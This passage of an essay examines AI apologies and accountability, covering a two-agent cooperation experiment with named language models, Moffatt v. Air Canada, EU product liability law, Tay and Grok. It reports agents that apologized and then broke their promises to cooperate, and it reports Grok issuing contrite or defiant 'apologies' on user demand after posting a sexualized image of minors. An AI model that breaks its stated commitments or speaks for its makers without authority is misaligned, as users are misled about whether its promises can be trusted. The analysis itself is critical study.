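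The four models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. Both agents in a pair always ran the same model. In 480 of the 8,640 two-agent records, the researchers told the agents only about the latest round. In another 7,680, they also told the agents about the previous round and said who had apologized after it. In the remaining 480, an agent that apologized could also compensate the other agent by taking on some of that agent's penalty points.

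In trial 150, for example, the researchers told one Gemini agent that it had defected while the other cooperated, which gave it 0 penalty points and the other agent 10. It apologized, proposed that they both cooperate from then on, and took over 5 of the other agent's points, leaving each with 5. Both then cooperated. Under the standard penalties, this would add 2 points to each agent's total. If the first agent had broken its word and defected, it would have added nothing to its own total and 10 points to the other's.

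The next table shows what happened when an agent apologized after being told that it alone had defected. The words columns cover the trials without compensation, and the payment columns cover 30 trials per model.

| Model | Cooperated after words alone | Other agent cooperated after words alone | Offered compensation | Average amount | Cooperated after paying | Both cooperated after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
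| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always did what their apologies implied they would. Both apologized almost every time they had defected, whether or not the other agent had defected too, and rarely when they had cooperated. After defecting alone, Claude cooperated in 73% of the trials in which it apologized and 41% of those in which it did not, so its apology was a useful but imperfect sign that it would cooperate.

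Mistral's apologies were much less informative. After both agents had defected, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time if it apologized and 94% of the time if it didn't. When it knew only about the latest round, it also apologized every time the other agent had exploited it, although it had done nothing wrong. In the trials without compensation, all 30 of these apologies led to both agents defecting.

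Compensation did not reliably make an apology more trustworthy. Mistral offered compensation most often, and its partner almost never cooperated afterwards. Both agents cooperated in 3 of 14 trials when Claude gave compensation, compared with 9 of 16 when it apologized without compensation. Uber's coupons could signal something because they cost the company money, but these models may not have treated giving up points as a loss.

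Claude's apologies also depended on the history it was given. When it alone had defected, it apologized about 70% of the time if the researchers had told it that both agents apologized after the previous round, but 23% of the time if they had told it that only Claude had. A person who stopped apologizing because the other party had not apologized last time would seem to be keeping score.

Some apparent broken promises may have resulted from confusion over the options' labels. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and in one trial Claude suggested "cooperating with mutual OptionA". In another, it urged both agents to choose Option A, transferred two points, and then chose Option A, which matched its proposal that both defect.

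### Why the game does not measure sincerity

Ufeoshi and colleagues say they measure whether words and actions match, not whether an agent is sincere. Helmreich holds that a sincere apology requires the intention to keep to it, and a single choice made straight after the apology is weak evidence of that intention. For example, a man who promises on Monday to stop shouting at his children gives little evidence that he will keep trying by being quiet at dinner that night.

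The agents also had little to regret, because they had not made the choices for which they apologized, and nothing to lose, because the trial ended before any new penalties could count. They did not remember their apologies. The researchers put each agent's earlier decision into the prompt for its next choice, and a model that reads that it apologized may cooperate simply because such stories usually continue that way.

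Each model was paired with a copy of itself, which makes the other agent's response hard to interpret. In the trials with compensation, the exploited agent went on to defect in 2 of 60 cases when both agents were GPT-5.5 and in 59 of 60 when both were Mistral. Mistral's apologies might therefore have worked better on GPT-5.5 than on another copy of Mistral. Because the models chose when to apologize and how much to pay, we also cannot tell whether the apologies or payments caused anything that followed.

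The failures are still informative, because if a model breaks its word at the next opportunity, with the apology still in the conversation, we have little reason to trust its promises about next month. A deployer could run a similar test on its own payment agent. After the agent has promised to read numbers back to customers, the deployer could send it further suspicious payments, some in the same conversation and some a week later, and count how often it reads the numbers back.

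### What a system has to give

Besides reforming, a wrongdoer may owe amends, such as effort, correction or money. Bennett's Bryson, who had trampled his neighbors' gardens, offered to work in them, and the offer meant something partly because he gave up his free time. The agent in version C could spend hours looking for another flat for the woman. That might help her a great deal, but the agent has no free time to give up. The company would pay the only cost, which is the computing.

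It can do more to correct what happened. It could write to the landlord, explain that the delay was not her fault, and ask whether the flat is still available or whether he will refund the application fee. In version B, it could also report that the landlord's account is legitimate, so that the next tenant's deposit goes through. These steps can be useful even if they involve no sacrifice. Bovens distinguishes amends that repair harm from amends that convey respect, and the agent can do some of the repair even if its work conveys little about how it regards her.

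Money is the most awkward form of amends, because the only money the agent can reach is hers. Moving $150 from her current account into her savings would leave her no better off. The company could give the agent a budget for refunds, as a hotel might let a receptionist take $50 off a bill, but then the company would be paying. Parents provide their child's pocket money too, but a boy who spends his on a neighbor's broken window gives up the sweets he would have bought. The agent would give up nothing, because it had no other use for the $150.

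### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal has ruled on who pays when a chatbot gives wrong information. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket date. He bought full-price return tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and applied within a week. But the airline's policy, published on another page of its website, did not allow bereavement refunds after travel.

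Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada says it also offered him a $200 coupon, which he did not accept. The admission, the plan to reform and the offer of amends came from the airline and its staff, not from the chatbot.

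In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024) took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.

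Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The fares and taxes he lists actually imply damages of $670.88, so he seems to have made a $20 slip in the airline's favor.)

The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today notes, and it does not settle whether a chatbot could ever be responsible in the philosophical sense. But it shows why a company should not be able to avoid paying by blaming its chatbot. If Air Canada had won on that point, Moffatt could have blamed only the chatbot, which owned nothing and could not have paid him.

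### What European law covers from December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *liability for defective products* (2024) is a directive that revises the European Union's rules on defective products. According to a European Parliament summary, the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

The directive counts software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product, and treats an AI system's provider as its manufacturer. An injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

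Under the directive, a manufacturer who can still update a product also still controls it. The manufacturer can therefore be liable if an update or the system's own learning makes the product defective after its sale. This fits AI agents, since the company, not the agent, decides on most of the lasting changes to the agent's conduct.

Only certain kinds of damage count, however:

- death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
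- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the loss or corruption of data not used for work.

Financial loss that does not follow from one of these, which lawyers call pure economic loss, is not enough for a claim under the directive. The woman therefore has no claim under it for a $150 fee or for a flat she never rented. If the agent had wiped her family photographs, she might have a claim for the cost of recovering them. She might also have a claim if losing the flat made her ill in a way that a doctor could certify, but she would still have to show that the agent was defective.

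The directive doesn't affect other claims, such as those for breach of contract or negligence, which depend on national law. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules.

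Countries are also moving at different speeds. Germany published its new law in October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes Spain as still at an early stage. Italy has gone further in one respect, with a decree that helps people harmed by AI systems prove what caused the harm and lets them claim directly from the liability insurer. The decree has been in force since September 30, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. Britain has not changed its law, but its Law Commission is consulting on whether to treat software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

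### Who can pay the $150

The woman's chances of recovering the application fee depend on the version of the case and on how she claims it.

| Basis for payment | Version B: the evidence justified the hold | Version C: the agent misread the number |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | No, because the fee is pure economic loss | No, for the same reason |
| A claim that the company was careless | Weak, unless the agent was slow to tell her about the hold | Stronger, though some legal systems limit such claims for purely financial loss |
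| A claim under her contract | Weak if the terms allow holds on suspicious payments | Stronger, unless the terms validly exclude liability for errors |
| A voluntary refund | Possible, and there is a good moral case for it | Possible, and she is owed it |

*Moffatt* supports her in version C, but imperfectly, because Moffatt relied on a false statement, while her loss came from something the agent did. The cases would be more alike if the agent had told her that the landlord's account was fraudulent and she had therefore stopped trying to pay him. In version B, she would find it hard to show that anyone was careless, so she may depend on the company's goodwill even if she has a moral claim to compensation for a justified hold.

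Her bank may not help either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that their own AI agents cause. So the deployer is the natural party for her to ask, because it offered her the agent and probably has a contract with her. If the developer's model was at fault, the deployer can try to recover the $150 from the developer, but she should not have to wait while they argue.

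## What developers and deployers can apologize for

Whoever refunds the $150, the woman in version C may also want an apology. An apology admits to an act, and the companies behind the agent can argue that it is not obvious which act is theirs. Nobody at either company decided to hold her payment. The developer trained a model that can do thousands of tasks, the deployer connected it to a fraud check, and neither had heard of her until she complained.

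### Responsibility gaps and many hands

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap that arises when "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). One of his examples, quoted in Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation, so the company could neither predict nor prevent the delay. Matthias adds that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning.

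The problem of many hands differs in that people did have control, but each had only a little. In version C, one team chose the model's training data, another wrote the agent's instructions, a tester ran some trials, and a manager set the launch date. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, quotes Helen Nissenbaum's remark that anyone looking for the person who should answer finds "an intricate web of causes and decisions". The woman would have nobody to write to in the harder cases that *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives, in which an agent's owner has died while the agent keeps running, or has hidden behind anonymous shell companies.

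Some philosophers deny that there are responsibility gaps. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not cause one, and Löhr reports the reply that the standard examples are either accidents or cases in which a company should have tested more. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. They think the real issue is a control gap, in which the causal control an agent exercises does not match the moral control it should have or imitate. The payment agent, for instance, had the power to stop the woman's deposit but perhaps could not weigh how that would affect her. The deployer can admit to having given it that power.

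The argument for a gap also depends on whether we describe the error as a single misreading or as part of a predictable error rate. Suppose the agent misreads one account number in 10,000 and handles a million payments a month. Anyone who has tested it properly can predict about 100 misreadings a month, though not that hers will be among them. The deployer chose to run that risk with its customers' money, even though it did not choose her misreading. A gap remains only for errors that no reasonable test would have revealed.

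### Goetze on moral entanglement

Goetze wants to explain why the makers of a system should answer for its errors even when they are not to blame. Strict liability, which makes someone pay regardless of fault, does not explain this, because it does not settle how we should judge that person morally. Goetze starts from a family dinner where a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologize, make sure the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being parents.

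Goetze calls the parents' connection to the act moral entanglement. People are morally entangled with what another person, animal or machine does when it is unclear how far their own agency is involved. Software developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the rewards and judge when training is complete. When a system causes harm, they therefore take on some of a guilty person's duties, such as apologizing, offering compensation, explaining what happened and changing the system.

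The main objection is that someone who is not at fault cannot honestly accept fault. Goetze (2021), in *Moral entanglement*, distinguishes three ways of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling obligations. A blameless developer can do only the last two, but that seems enough to meet the minimum standard for an apology if the wording is careful. The developer could say, "Our agent misread your number. That was wrong, and we answer for what it does." This admits what happened and that it was wrong, and accepts responsibility. It does not accept blame, which is on Smith's list, so it is a less complete apology than a company could give if it had known about the problem and ignored it.

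Another difficulty is the strength of the duty, which for Goetze depends on how central the connection is to a person's identity, so parents owe more for their children than citizens owe for their country. This has odd results for software. An engineer who loves her work would owe the woman more than a bored colleague who wrote the same amount of code. Many people would also have some reason to apologize to the woman. It makes more sense for the company to apologize, assuming companies can, because it sells the agent and its duty does not depend on how its employees feel about their jobs.

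### Kiener on taking responsibility

Kiener (2025) describes how taking responsibility could be a normative power, an ability to change what people owe one another by saying so. For example, if I promise to help you move house on Saturday, I owe you my help because I said so. Similarly, someone who helped build or run an AI system could say "I will answer for this", and would then owe the victim an explanation and further help, even if nobody owed these before.

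People can voluntarily take on only a duty to answer for what happens, which is a lighter burden than blame. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. But blame is a response to a fault, and a commander who has done nothing wrong is not at fault just because they volunteered to be blamed.

A company can decline the duty, but a regulator could require companies to accept it before they release an agent. Apologies raise a further problem, because an apology admits a responsibility that the speaker already has, whereas this power creates a new one. A deployer that makes itself answerable for the misreading only afterwards has no earlier responsibility to admit. Taking responsibility early solves this problem too. If a deployer tells customers at launch "We answer for every payment our agent handles", it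 will have a responsibility to admit when the agent gets one wrong.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the problem with AI is an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. He holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault. The model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck, and the parents are entitled to an account from him. If the lorry drove itself, engineers, testers, compliance officers and interface designers might all have played a part in the death.

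The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees about the driver. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. Even if Kiener is right that the driver owes an answer, that answer may fall short of an apology. Kiener suggests that the driver could say, "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control", which is closer to an excuse. Kiener's view therefore suits version B better than version C. In version B the company did nothing wrong, but it caused a loss it was supposed to guard against, so it owes the woman an account. Because she needs one clear answer rather than several partial ones, the deployer should give it and settle the rest with the developer.

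### Four things to apologize for

A company whose agent has overridden a user might apologize for any of four things:

- the rule that led to the override, such as an instruction to hold every payment that fails the fraud check, without asking the customer first
- poor testing before release
- the agent's single error
- slow disclosure, meaning that the company knew what had happened and took too long to tell her.

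Only the single error requires a theory like Goetze's or Kiener's. People at the companies made the other three choices themselves.

| | Version A: real fraud | Version B: honest account, good evidence | Version C: misread number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | No, unless it should have made the agent ask her first | The same | The same, and perhaps for leaving out a step that compares the two numbers |
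| Poor testing | No, since it did not affect her | Only if better tests would have shown that the check flags too many honest accounts | Yes, if tests would have shown how often the agent misreads numbers |
| The single error | There was none | There was none, given the evidence | Yes, as the party that answers for the agent |
| Slow disclosure | Yes, if it happened | Yes, if it happened | Yes, if it happened |

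The developer and the deployer may have different things to admit. If the developer knew that its model often miscopied long numbers and did not tell its customers, it should apologize for that. If it published the error rate and warned against using the model for payments, the deployer is at fault for ignoring the warning.

A company will find it most convenient to apologize only for the single error. "Our agent made a mistake" is true in version C, but it makes one of 100 predictable misreadings sound like bad luck. If the deployer skipped the tests to meet a launch date, that was the more serious wrong, and an apology that omits it misleads her about what happened.

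### Rules that a company means to keep

In version B, the deployer will probably keep holding payments that look fraudulent, and it should, so it cannot sincerely apologize for that rule. But if the company says "We would do it again", the woman may suspect that it doesn't care about her flat.

Kiener uses the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we justifiably fail to act on becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Someone who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, but couldn't, should take them tomorrow or make it up to them in another way. The deployer had a reason to send the deposit by 5 pm. After a justified hold, the next best thing might be to explain the delay to the landlord, release the money as soon as the account checks out, and refund the $150. The company can do this each time the rule harms an honest customer, without promising to drop the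 rule.

A company could abuse this by keeping a bad rule and refunding the customers it harms. If asking customers first would prevent half of the mistaken holds, a deployer that doesn't ask is still wronging them, even if it pays them afterwards. It should defend part of the rule and apologize for the rest: "We will go on holding payments that look fraudulent. We should have asked you first, and from today the agent will." If a company admits that a rule is wrong but keeps it because it is profitable, its apology is insincere, and the woman would learn more from an honest defense of the rule.

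### Microsoft and Tay

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay picked up language from the people who talked to it, and within a day users had led it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft took it offline. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote on Microsoft's blog that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets from Tay".

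Microsoft could have used the manufacturer's defense in the elevator case, since strangers had changed Tay's behavior after its release. Lee mentioned a "coordinated attack" by some users, but he also wrote that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" and that "we take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". His apology meets the minimum standard because he apologized for the tweets and accepted blame for Microsoft's own failure to prepare.

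The apology was less complete in other ways. Lee addressed the public rather than the people the messages had insulted, and he offered those people nothing. He promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. A week after the launch, Tay briefly came back online, by accident according to Microsoft, and posted about taking drugs before the company removed it again. That was a poor start to reform, though Microsoft then kept Tay offline.

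### Grok's two statements

On December 28, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X, generated and posted a sexualized image of two girls whose ages it later estimated at 12 to 16. Within days, a statement signed "Grok" appeared on X. It used the words "I deeply regret" about the incident, called it "a failure in safeguards", and claimed that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues".

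xAI did not write it. According to *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*, a user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology note" that would also explain the incident to people who had not heard about it. A different user asked it to "issue a defiant non-apology", and Grok produced one. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reproduces both. The defiant statement dismissed the image as "just pixels", told critics to log off, and ended "Unapologetically, Grok". Other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from Star Wars. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* describes the contrite request slightly differently, as a demand for a "sincere apology", but agrees that it came from a user.

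Many news outlets nevertheless reported the contrite statement as an admission by Grok or its makers. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects examples. Newsweek's headline said that Grok "Apologizes". CNBC reported that Grok had said it was "urgently fixing" the problem, and a Reuters headline began "Grok says". Engadget put "apology" in quotation marks. The Daily Beast's headline said that X "Admits" what Grok had done, although the article mentioned the user's demand. Techdirt notes that Reuters later changed its headline and added reporting.

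Meanwhile, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported on January 2 that it had found no official acknowledgment in the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team or Musk. Chan's *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (2026) reported that journalists who asked xAI for comment received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". On January 3, X's safety team posted that X removes child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and permanently suspends accounts. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), the team blamed users for their prompts and did not apologize for what Grok could do.

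The claim that xAI was reviewing the problem also had little visible effect at first. Techdirt reports that on January 6 Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress, all published by Grok in under five minutes. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that in mid-January, after several governments had protested or opened investigations, X said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing through Grok on X, but only where such images are illegal. In the statement quoted there, X described its commitment to safety and did not admit fault.

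The contrite statement is worded better than many corporate apologies. It names the act, says that the act violated ethical standards and may have broken American law, and expresses regret. But a user chose to request an apology and set its tone, and another user got the opposite just as easily. Neither statement had more authority than the other, so neither could be xAI's position. Both began "Dear Community", so they did not address the girls or their families. Techdirt concludes that a language model cannot apologize at all, but even a chatbot that could apologize for itself would not have been apologizing for xAI.

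The later block was a partial reform without an apology. As with an unexplained $150 credit, the people in the images had to guess whether the company thought it had wronged them or only wanted to avoid a fine.

### OpenAI in Australia

In October 2026 OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary hearing that its response to a breach was "not good enough". People at the company decided how to respond, so no responsibility gap prevents the company from apologizing for the response, as distinct from the breach itself. This makes the statement a more useful admission than "our system made an error" would have been.

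On their own, though, they are not quite an apology. A student can say that her essay was not good enough without thinking that she wronged anyone. To apologize, OpenAI would have to say what it should have done, for instance whom it should have told and how soon, and accept responsibility for not doing it. It would also have to address the people its poor response affected. A parliamentary committee can demand an explanation on their behalf, but it cannot accept an apology for them.

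### The system as spokesperson

Grok was not speaking for xAI, but a company might want its system to speak on its behalf. On the representation view of state apologies, the speaker needs authority to speak for the state but doesn't need to feel remorse. The same would be true of a system that delivers its developer's apology.

Many researchers treat a chatbot as a proxy for its owner, who then has to answer for what it says. Löhr thinks this fails to make sense of our conversations with chatbots. For example, a home assistant might get a film's starting time wrong and then say, "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future." A promise is owed to a particular person, who can complain if the speaker breaks it. In Löhr's view, either chatbots do not really speak, or we need a broader concept of responsibility.

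A company can agree to stand behind a short list of statements by its chatbot, even if Löhr is right about chatbots that talk about everything. A shop assistant's offer of 10% off binds the shop because the shop has let its staff make such offers. A deployer could likewise announce that its payment agent may admit errors in handling a payment and promise refunds of up to $500. Someone with the power to commit the company's money would have to approve this, and customers would need to know about it.

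The company would also need control over when the system apologizes and what it admits. A press officer who issued a defiant statement because a stranger asked for one would soon be fired. Grok wrote one on request, and Futurism's *Buck Stopper* reports that in another post it used "we" when acknowledging the inappropriate requests, although xAI had not confirmed anything. A deployer could test its agent by having people ask for a groveling apology, a defiant one and a comic one about the same hold. The official message should depend on the payment records, and if it changes with the request, the agent is not ready to speak for the company.

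An apology for the rule, the testing or slow disclosure should come from an officer who has looked into what happened, even if the agent delivers the text. The agent can report from its records that it checked 4471 instead of 4417. It cannot report whether a manager canceled the tests or left the complaint unaddressed for a month unless someone tells it, and the people who could tell it have an interest in keeping quiet.

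A company that withheld this authority would still be responsible for what its system writes. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt for its chatbot's false statement about fares, even though it had never approved the statement. Although a company can mislead people by accident in this way, it can apologize only by deciding to accept responsibility. If a system publishes an apology that the company has not authorized, the company should promptly adopt or disown it. xAI stayed silent, so readers had to work out for themselves whether anyone was reviewing anything.

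In version C, an authorized message might read: "We held your deposit because we checked the wrong account number. That was our mistake, and you lost the flat because of it. We will refund your $150 application fee by Friday. Ana Ruiz, who runs our payments team, is looking into why we didn't catch the error, and you can reach her at this number." Naming a person matters partly because some evidence suggests that an apology from a machine shifts blame onto the machine. Ana Ruiz would also have to know that the agent had sent the message, or the refund might never arrive.

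## Whether an AI system should say sorry at all

An agent can deliver a company's apology when the company authorizes it to admit a mistake and makes a named person responsible for the message. Most chatbot apologies have no such backing. The chatbot writes that it is sorry when a user complains. Even if these messages are not really apologies, designers have to decide whether their systems should keep producing them.

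There are practical reasons to let AI systems apologize. In several experiments, robots that apologized for an error won back some of their users' trust. An apology can also keep a conversation going after a misunderstanding. And a machine that handles complaints spares human workers the exhausting job of staying calm and contrite with angry strangers all day.

An episode of a Japanese comic by Osamu Akimoto shows how an apology from a robot can go wrong. The hero's reception robots malfunction and start laughing, so he has a "Sorry Robot" apologize for him at a press conference, and the public is outraged.

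### Blaming the machine

The philosopher Makoto Kureha discusses this comic while asking whether developers may make robots apologize. He begins with an argument that they may not:

1. Someone who apologizes accepts responsibility.
2. Present robots cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. When a robot apologizes, people tend to hold it responsible.
4. So robot apologies lead people to blame the machine for what its developers or operators should answer for.

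Kureha calls this the misattribution of responsibility, and he thinks it does harm in several ways. If the woman in version C accepts the agent's apology, she may never ask the deployer why nothing caught the wrong number, and the deployer then has less reason to fix the problem. She may also trust the agent too much. Kureha cites a worry that if a robot in a children's hospital accidentally hurts a child, apologizes and promises to do better, it may win the child's trust even if nobody has improved it. In the long run, human apologies might also come to mean less.

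The third step is a claim about psychology, for which Kureha cites studies in which people held robots responsible for their actions, though less so than a person. Other research suggests that people resist the idea that robots have feelings but more readily credit them with self-control and moral judgment. A user could therefore be sure that the agent feels nothing and still blame it for the mistake.

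Kureha's main example is Erica, an android built by Hiroshi Ishiguro and his colleagues. When Erica fails to make out what someone has said, it apologizes and asks them to repeat it. If that doesn't work, it asks them to speak louder or more clearly. The designers wanted the robot to take some of the blame first so that the user would accept a share and cooperate, but the people who built the speech recognition take none of it.

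These findings leave a gap in the argument, because the woman could blame the agent and still be just as angry with the company. To show that a machine's apology protects the company, researchers would need to give some people the apology and others only the facts, then ask both groups what the company owes.

One suggestion is for a robot to send its developers an error report whenever it apologizes. Kureha thinks such reports would be useful but insufficient, since the user cannot tell whether anyone acts on them. A person who apologizes usually commits to putting things right, and in his view a robot's apology contains no such commitment.

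His argument also assumes that no human apologizes alongside the robot. If one does, he says, it is unclear why the robot needs to be involved. In version C, the agent needs to be involved because at one minute past five it is there with the records and nobody from the company is. It can tell the woman what happened and who will take responsibility, as long as its wording doesn't suggest that the agent itself will.

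### Small apologies

Kureha allows that robots may sometimes apologize. When the robot Erica mishears someone, nobody behind it has done anything seriously wrong, and the person only has to repeat a sentence. If the person blames Erica rather than its programmers, the consequences are minor. He compares this to a robot that praises itself for a good conversation, which takes credit that belongs to its makers but hurts nobody.

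People also apologize for things they aren't responsible for, and we usually tolerate it. When the Japanese ski jumper Sara Takanashi was disqualified at the Beijing Olympics for breaking the rules on ski suits, she apologized, which started a public debate about whether she needed to. Some businesses charge a fee to supply agents who apologize for what their clients have done. Kureha thinks it is unfair to demand more of robots than of ourselves.

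He therefore recommends judging each case by how serious the fault of the people behind the robot is, how far the user really believes that the robot is to blame, and how the apology affects what people do. Small children call for special care because they may not separate fiction from reality. He gives Tay as an example of a serious case, and he thinks Microsoft was right to apologize itself.

A machine can apologize on a much larger scale than a person can, which makes the comparison with human apologies weaker than it looks. Suppose again that the payment agent misreads 100 account numbers a month. It would send 100 apologies, and each customer would see one small slip. Only someone who could add up the complaints would see that the company had failed to prevent a common error. The apologies could therefore help to hide a serious fault, even if each one did almost no harm.

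Designers also have to choose the agent's wording before they know how serious an error will be. The same misreading might delay a magazine subscription or cause someone to lose a flat, and the agent may not know which.

### A robot that never apologizes

Kureha first takes human customs as his guide, then questions them. People often expect an apology for a trivial lapse, yet let others escape responsibility for serious wrongs with phrases such as "I am sorry if I hurt your feelings". A robot that copies people will spread both habits.

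Kureha therefore proposes a robot that is able to apologize but always chooses not to, even where custom demands it, so that people start to question the custom. He calls this approach critical robotics and takes the idea partly from "weak robots", such as a trash can on wheels that finds litter but has to get people to pick it up. By needing help, such a robot challenges the assumption that it is best to manage everything alone.

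Kureha admits that nobody yet knows how to design a robot like this that users would accept. People would have to see its silence as a choice without overestimating what it can do, and these aims conflict.

The proposal is also a form of social criticism, and a woman who has just lost a flat is the wrong person to try it on. But a milder version makes sense for a payment agent. An agent that never writes "I'm sorry" can still write "The agent checked the wrong number", which admits the mistake without expressing any feeling. For trivial matters it can leave out the admission too and write "Please repeat the last four digits", which works as well as a long apology for not having understood.

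### Apologies as make-believe

A defender of robot apologies might reply to Kureha that nobody is really fooled. In one experiment, people hesitated to switch off a robot that begged them not to, yet people who behave this way generally say that robots have no feelings. They may only be playing along, as we do when a film frightens us. If so, a user could accept a make-believe apology from an agent without holding it responsible for anything.

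Kureha gives two answers. First, people seem to attribute some responsibility to robots even when researchers ask them directly, so they may be playing along about the robot's feelings but not about its fault. Second, fiction can change how people behave. He thinks the risk is greater with robots than with films, because users help shape what happens and the robot acts in the real world. The payment agent, for instance, controls real money.

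The philosopher Fintan Mallory has developed a similar view of chatbots, known as fictionalism. He holds that a chatbot cannot literally assert anything, but users make believe that it can. They need not do this consciously, as long as they would recognize the pretense if challenged. Magnus and colleagues ask whether this view could be extended to apologies.

Mallory relies on the philosopher Kendall Walton's distinction between make-believe that is about the imagined content and make-believe that is a way of dealing with the real world. When a child climbs on a couch and pretends that it is a fire engine, the point is the imagined fire engine, and a bathtub would do just as well as the couch. But when a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, you are both using the story of the Greek hunter to find a part of the sky, and neither of you cares about the hunter himself.

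If a user asks a chatbot when a museum opens and pretends that it is telling her the answer, she can learn when the museum opens, provided the chatbot is reliable. Magnus and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument, but they deny that pretending works for apologies. If she pretends that the chatbot has apologized, she gets only the further pretense that it regrets something. They imagine a computer game character that apologizes to the player for forgetting the player's real birthday. The player can play along, but it is hard to see what she would gain from it outside the game.

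They concede that users could learn something from a chatbot's apologies if it apologized more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologize when it had made none. The pretense would then have a use in the real world.

Suppose the payment agent wrote "I'm sorry" in version C but never in versions A or B. The woman could then infer from the phrase that the agent had made a mistake, without having to believe that it felt anything. But she would learn more from "The agent checked the wrong number," which states the mistake directly and requires no pretense.

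This argument overlooks that "sorry" can be modestly useful for conveying factual information. In a message such as "Sorry, your booking is for 6 pm", readers can tell from "sorry" that the new time replaces an earlier one, without a separate sentence to explain it. But the tests by Alnasser and colleagues suggest that present chatbots don't use the word reliably enough for it to serve this purpose.

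### Which apologies people prefer

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) studied what people want from a chatbot that has made a mistake. The team included Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, who deny that chatbots can really apologize. The team registered its plan in advance and analyzed the answers of 162 people recruited online. Each participant read conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gives the wrong time for a reservation. In another, it suggests that she become a nurse or a teacher, apparently because she is a woman. In the third, it cites an article that does not exist.

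Participants then chose between two replies with the same correction but different apologies. A rote apology was only "I'm sorry". An explanatory one included the cause of the error, such as a failure to account for the time zone. An empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described how the error might have affected Alice.

| The chatbot's mistake | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
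|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Gender stereotype | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

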